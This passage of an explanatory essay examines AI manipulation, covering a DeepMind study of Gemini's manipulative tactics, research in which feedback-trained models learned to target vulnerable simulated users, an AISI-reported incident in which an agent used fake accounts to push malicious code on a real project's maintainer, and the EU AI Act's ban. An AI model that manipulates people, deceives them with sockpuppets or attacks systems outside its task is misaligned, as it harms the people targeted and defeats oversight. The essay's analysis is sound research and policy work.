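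In a much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a question about public policy, investments or food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over. In half of these chats, the researchers told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. Participants could then act on their views, for instance by giving up part of a small bonus to support a campaign group the researchers had invented.

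A second language model checked Gemini's replies in the policy chats for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was not. Even without those instructions, Gemini had a side to argue for, and pursuing a goal may be enough to produce such tactics.

Using more tactics did not reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions of Gemini influenced people more than the cards did, but the researchers detected no difference between the two versions. Results for investments were mostly similar. In the health conversations, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did.

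People were also less likely to adopt Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to adopt it where Gemini disparaged some group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

The study therefore needs two measures, one for how often a model uses manipulative tactics and one for how much it changes what people think and do. The second measure cannot identify manipulation by itself because good arguments also change minds, so Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy".

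Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, show why it can be hard to tell good arguments from manipulation. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise their main result, political chatbots persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, while tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models mattered less. This resembles open persuasion, which works by giving people reasons, but the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A voter could carefully weigh everything a chatbot told her and still be misled because some of it was false.

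Here too the chatbots had instructions to persuade, which are not instructions to lie. A model that writes something false may have no representation of the truth to hide. In that case, the false statement would be an error rather than a deception on Berger's definition, but it would count as manipulation on Tarsney's if it led voters away from what they would choose with full information.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

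*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes manipulation in terms of a training incentive instead of an intention. Williams and Carroll trained language models by rewarding them for positive feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from users simulated by another program. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception, although they were rewarded only for pleasing users. Even when 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

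This comes close to the imaginary case of the Instagram engineer whose algorithm showed people far-right videos. It also fits Pepp and colleagues' definition well, because the models kept manipulating people because of how this affected the feedback they received. We would have no reason to expect a model that had only copied emotional language from novels to use it only on the users on whom it worked.

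The selectivity also looks like intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. But a model might have learned something simpler than a plan, such as that certain phrases earn a reward when a message contains signs of loneliness. The experiment shows what such training can teach a model, but because software played the users, it doesn't show how often real people would be manipulated.

The 2% result shows why a chatbot's harmful behavior can be hard to detect. A company that reviewed 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect only two to involve a vulnerable user, and could easily conclude that the chatbot was harmless.

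Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, infer intentions from a model's text. They use "hidden intentions" to mean covert agendas in the output that can steer what users believe or do, whether somebody planted them or they arose in training. Their ten categories include commercial manipulation, emotional manipulation, false claims of expertise and vagueness that seems deliberate. For each category, they wrote five prompts designed to elicit the behaviour and tested them on three publicly available models. Every model produced at least one example of the category being tested. The researchers wanted to show that such outputs exist, so the results do not indicate how common they are.

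The word "intentions" overstates what this method can show. In one of their examples of commercial manipulation, a very small model asked to compare two makes of car wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet." The phrase could put someone off buying a Chevrolet, but it looks at least as much like a slip as an attempt to sell the other car. To tell the two apart, one could ask the same question many times, varying the order of the makes, and see whether the model kept favouring one.

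### Fake supporters for a piece of code

Models can also try to influence people who never chose to talk to them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave agents cybersecurity tasks and internet access. In the most serious incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. According to The Record, it created several accounts and used them to endorse its own proposal. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute's statement that the agent used the false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

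Strangers routinely ask maintainers to accept changes, and this maintainer understood that somebody wanted this one accepted. The fake accounts hid that the person asking and the people agreeing were all the same agent. Additional endorsements add support only if people reach them independently, so each new account only appeared to give the maintainer another reason to approve the code.

Hiding who was asking also took away many of the ways people deal with a request. A maintainer who knows who wants something can look at that person's earlier work, ask why they want it, and hold them to account if it goes wrong. The campaign for the malicious code could work only as long as the maintainer did not know who was behind it, whereas a manager who texts a worker loses nothing if she knows who he is, and usually needs her to know.

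It is less clear whether the agent meant to deceive a real person. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The agent's intent made little difference to the maintainer, because the endorsements were worthless either way.

### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. On 4 February, the European Commission published guidelines on interpreting the ban. Its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

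The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides differently.
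4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The table applies the conditions to the language course's tearful message and to one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot that gets some users to exercise excessively without rest or water.

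| Condition | Tearful message about renewing | Well-being chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| On the market or in use | Yes | Yes |
| Technique | Deceptive, because the deadline is false | Manipulative, because it exploits users' vulnerabilities |
| Distorted behaviour | Yes, if the false deadline is likely to make people renew | Yes, if some users are likely to follow advice they would otherwise have ignored |
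| Significant harm | Probably not, since a year costs $60 | Yes, for instance a heart attack |

The ban therefore probably doesn't cover the tearful message, however manipulative it is. The well-being chatbot falls under the ban if its provider failed to take appropriate precautions, even if the provider only wanted to help people stay healthy.

### "The objective, or the effect"

The third condition is that a technique has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The effect alone would be enough, even if no person, company or system had that objective. According to the Commission, the objective may belong to the company that provides the system, to whoever uses it, or to the system itself. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "implicit" objectives that nobody programmed. A court could therefore find that a chatbot had a manipulative objective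 without finding that it had beliefs or desires.

The Commission says a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training text, or because people rate them well, whether or not the provider wants it to. It cites Carroll and colleagues' paper for the first possibility, and the second resembles what Williams and Carroll found. On this reading, a chatbot that pleads only because it has copied pleading marketing emails can still fall under the ban. Philosophers who define manipulation by its function have more trouble classifying such a case.

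A company could argue that the second condition still requires somebody to have chosen the manipulative technique on purpose, even if its effect on people was an accident. The word "purposefully" describes the technique, while "objective, or the effect" describes the distortion of behaviour. The Commission avoids this result by counting techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. It exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely. A model's ordinary factual mistakes may be exempt on similar grounds.

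The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the ban, because people need protection from a harmful chatbot no matter who designed its tactics. But the Commission also states in its guidelines that courts and regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, since they carry the highest fines. The Court of Justice could therefore give "purposefully" more weight than the Commission does.

In practice, the Commission's reading shifts the test from what the speaker intended to whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. This is closer to how the law treats the keeper of a dangerous animal than to how it treats a liar.

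The ban does not require the influence to be hidden. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can also protect people who notice a technique but cannot resist it. It could therefore cover an obvious guilt trip, which the account of manipulation as hidden influence leaves out.

Regulators normally judge whether a technique impairs people's decisions by considering an average member of the group it affects. They need not prove that anyone has already made a worse decision if there is enough evidence that the technique is likely to have that effect. Experiments like that of Sabour and colleagues can supply such evidence because they compare what people choose with and without the manipulation. However, the average person is a poor test for a model that behaves well with 98% of its users. The guidelines allow regulators to consider particular individuals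 instead when the manipulation is tailored to them.

### Enforcing the ban

National authorities enforce the ban, either on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported in July that the Commission was also adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor AI companies, and that it listed "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks the rules cover. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the rules faced their first test in October, over incidents at AI labs. Legislators have also extended Article 5. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material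 or sexual images of people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Manipulation is harder to detect than a banned image. Srivastav and colleagues built a set of 4,000 prompts, half designed to trigger one of ten hidden agendas, and tested whether software could recognise the agendas in the answers. Simple classifiers often failed when an agenda appeared in an unfamiliar context, and they flagged harmless answers that used similar words. Language models acting as judges did well under controlled conditions but became unreliable when they were not told what to look for, and using more capable models did not solve the problem.

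Detecting manipulation is difficult partly because, when it is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 100,000 messages are manipulative, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 manipulative messages and 999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in twelve will be right. Investigators may do better to examine how a company trained its chatbot and what it rewarded the chatbot for, because knowing that it rewarded renewals or time online helps them decide where to look.

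### What the ban leaves to ordinary advice

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about the system's objectives and as giving people accurate information they can evaluate for themselves, though it can appeal to emotions as well as reason. The plain message about the language course fits nearly all of this description, because it tells the user that the company earns money if she renews. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and personalised recommendations can also be lawful. Consent also matters. In one of the Commission's examples, an app uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. This is not manipulative if the app is open about it and the users freely agree to it.

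A companion app can make itself appealing and keep users engaged without violating the ban, as long as it does not use other manipulative techniques in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Most of the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues tested would probably be allowed if they only made someone stay another minute. The same plea repeated every night for a year might be banned, because the Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up slowly. One of its examples of significant harm is a companion that makes people emotionally dependent on it, with risks that include suicidal behaviour.

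Other laws cover some of what the ban leaves out. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, so it could well apply to the false deadline in the tearful message. Since August 2026, AI companies must make clear to consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot, but the user still wouldn't learn from this why it recommends another year. The Commission accepts that a chatbot can deceive people despite such a notice, as one deceived the man who set out to meet "Big sis Billie."

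The hardest cases for the law may be those where a chatbot writes nothing false and puts no pressure on anyone. Suppose the language course's chatbot gives accurate reasons for renewing but never mentions a better and cheaper course. The user loses some money, though hardly enough to count as significant harm. Consumer law might still help her, since the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. But a human salesperson may also keep quiet about a competitor's course, and neither the ban nor the guidelines settle how much more than a salesperson a chatbot has to tell her.
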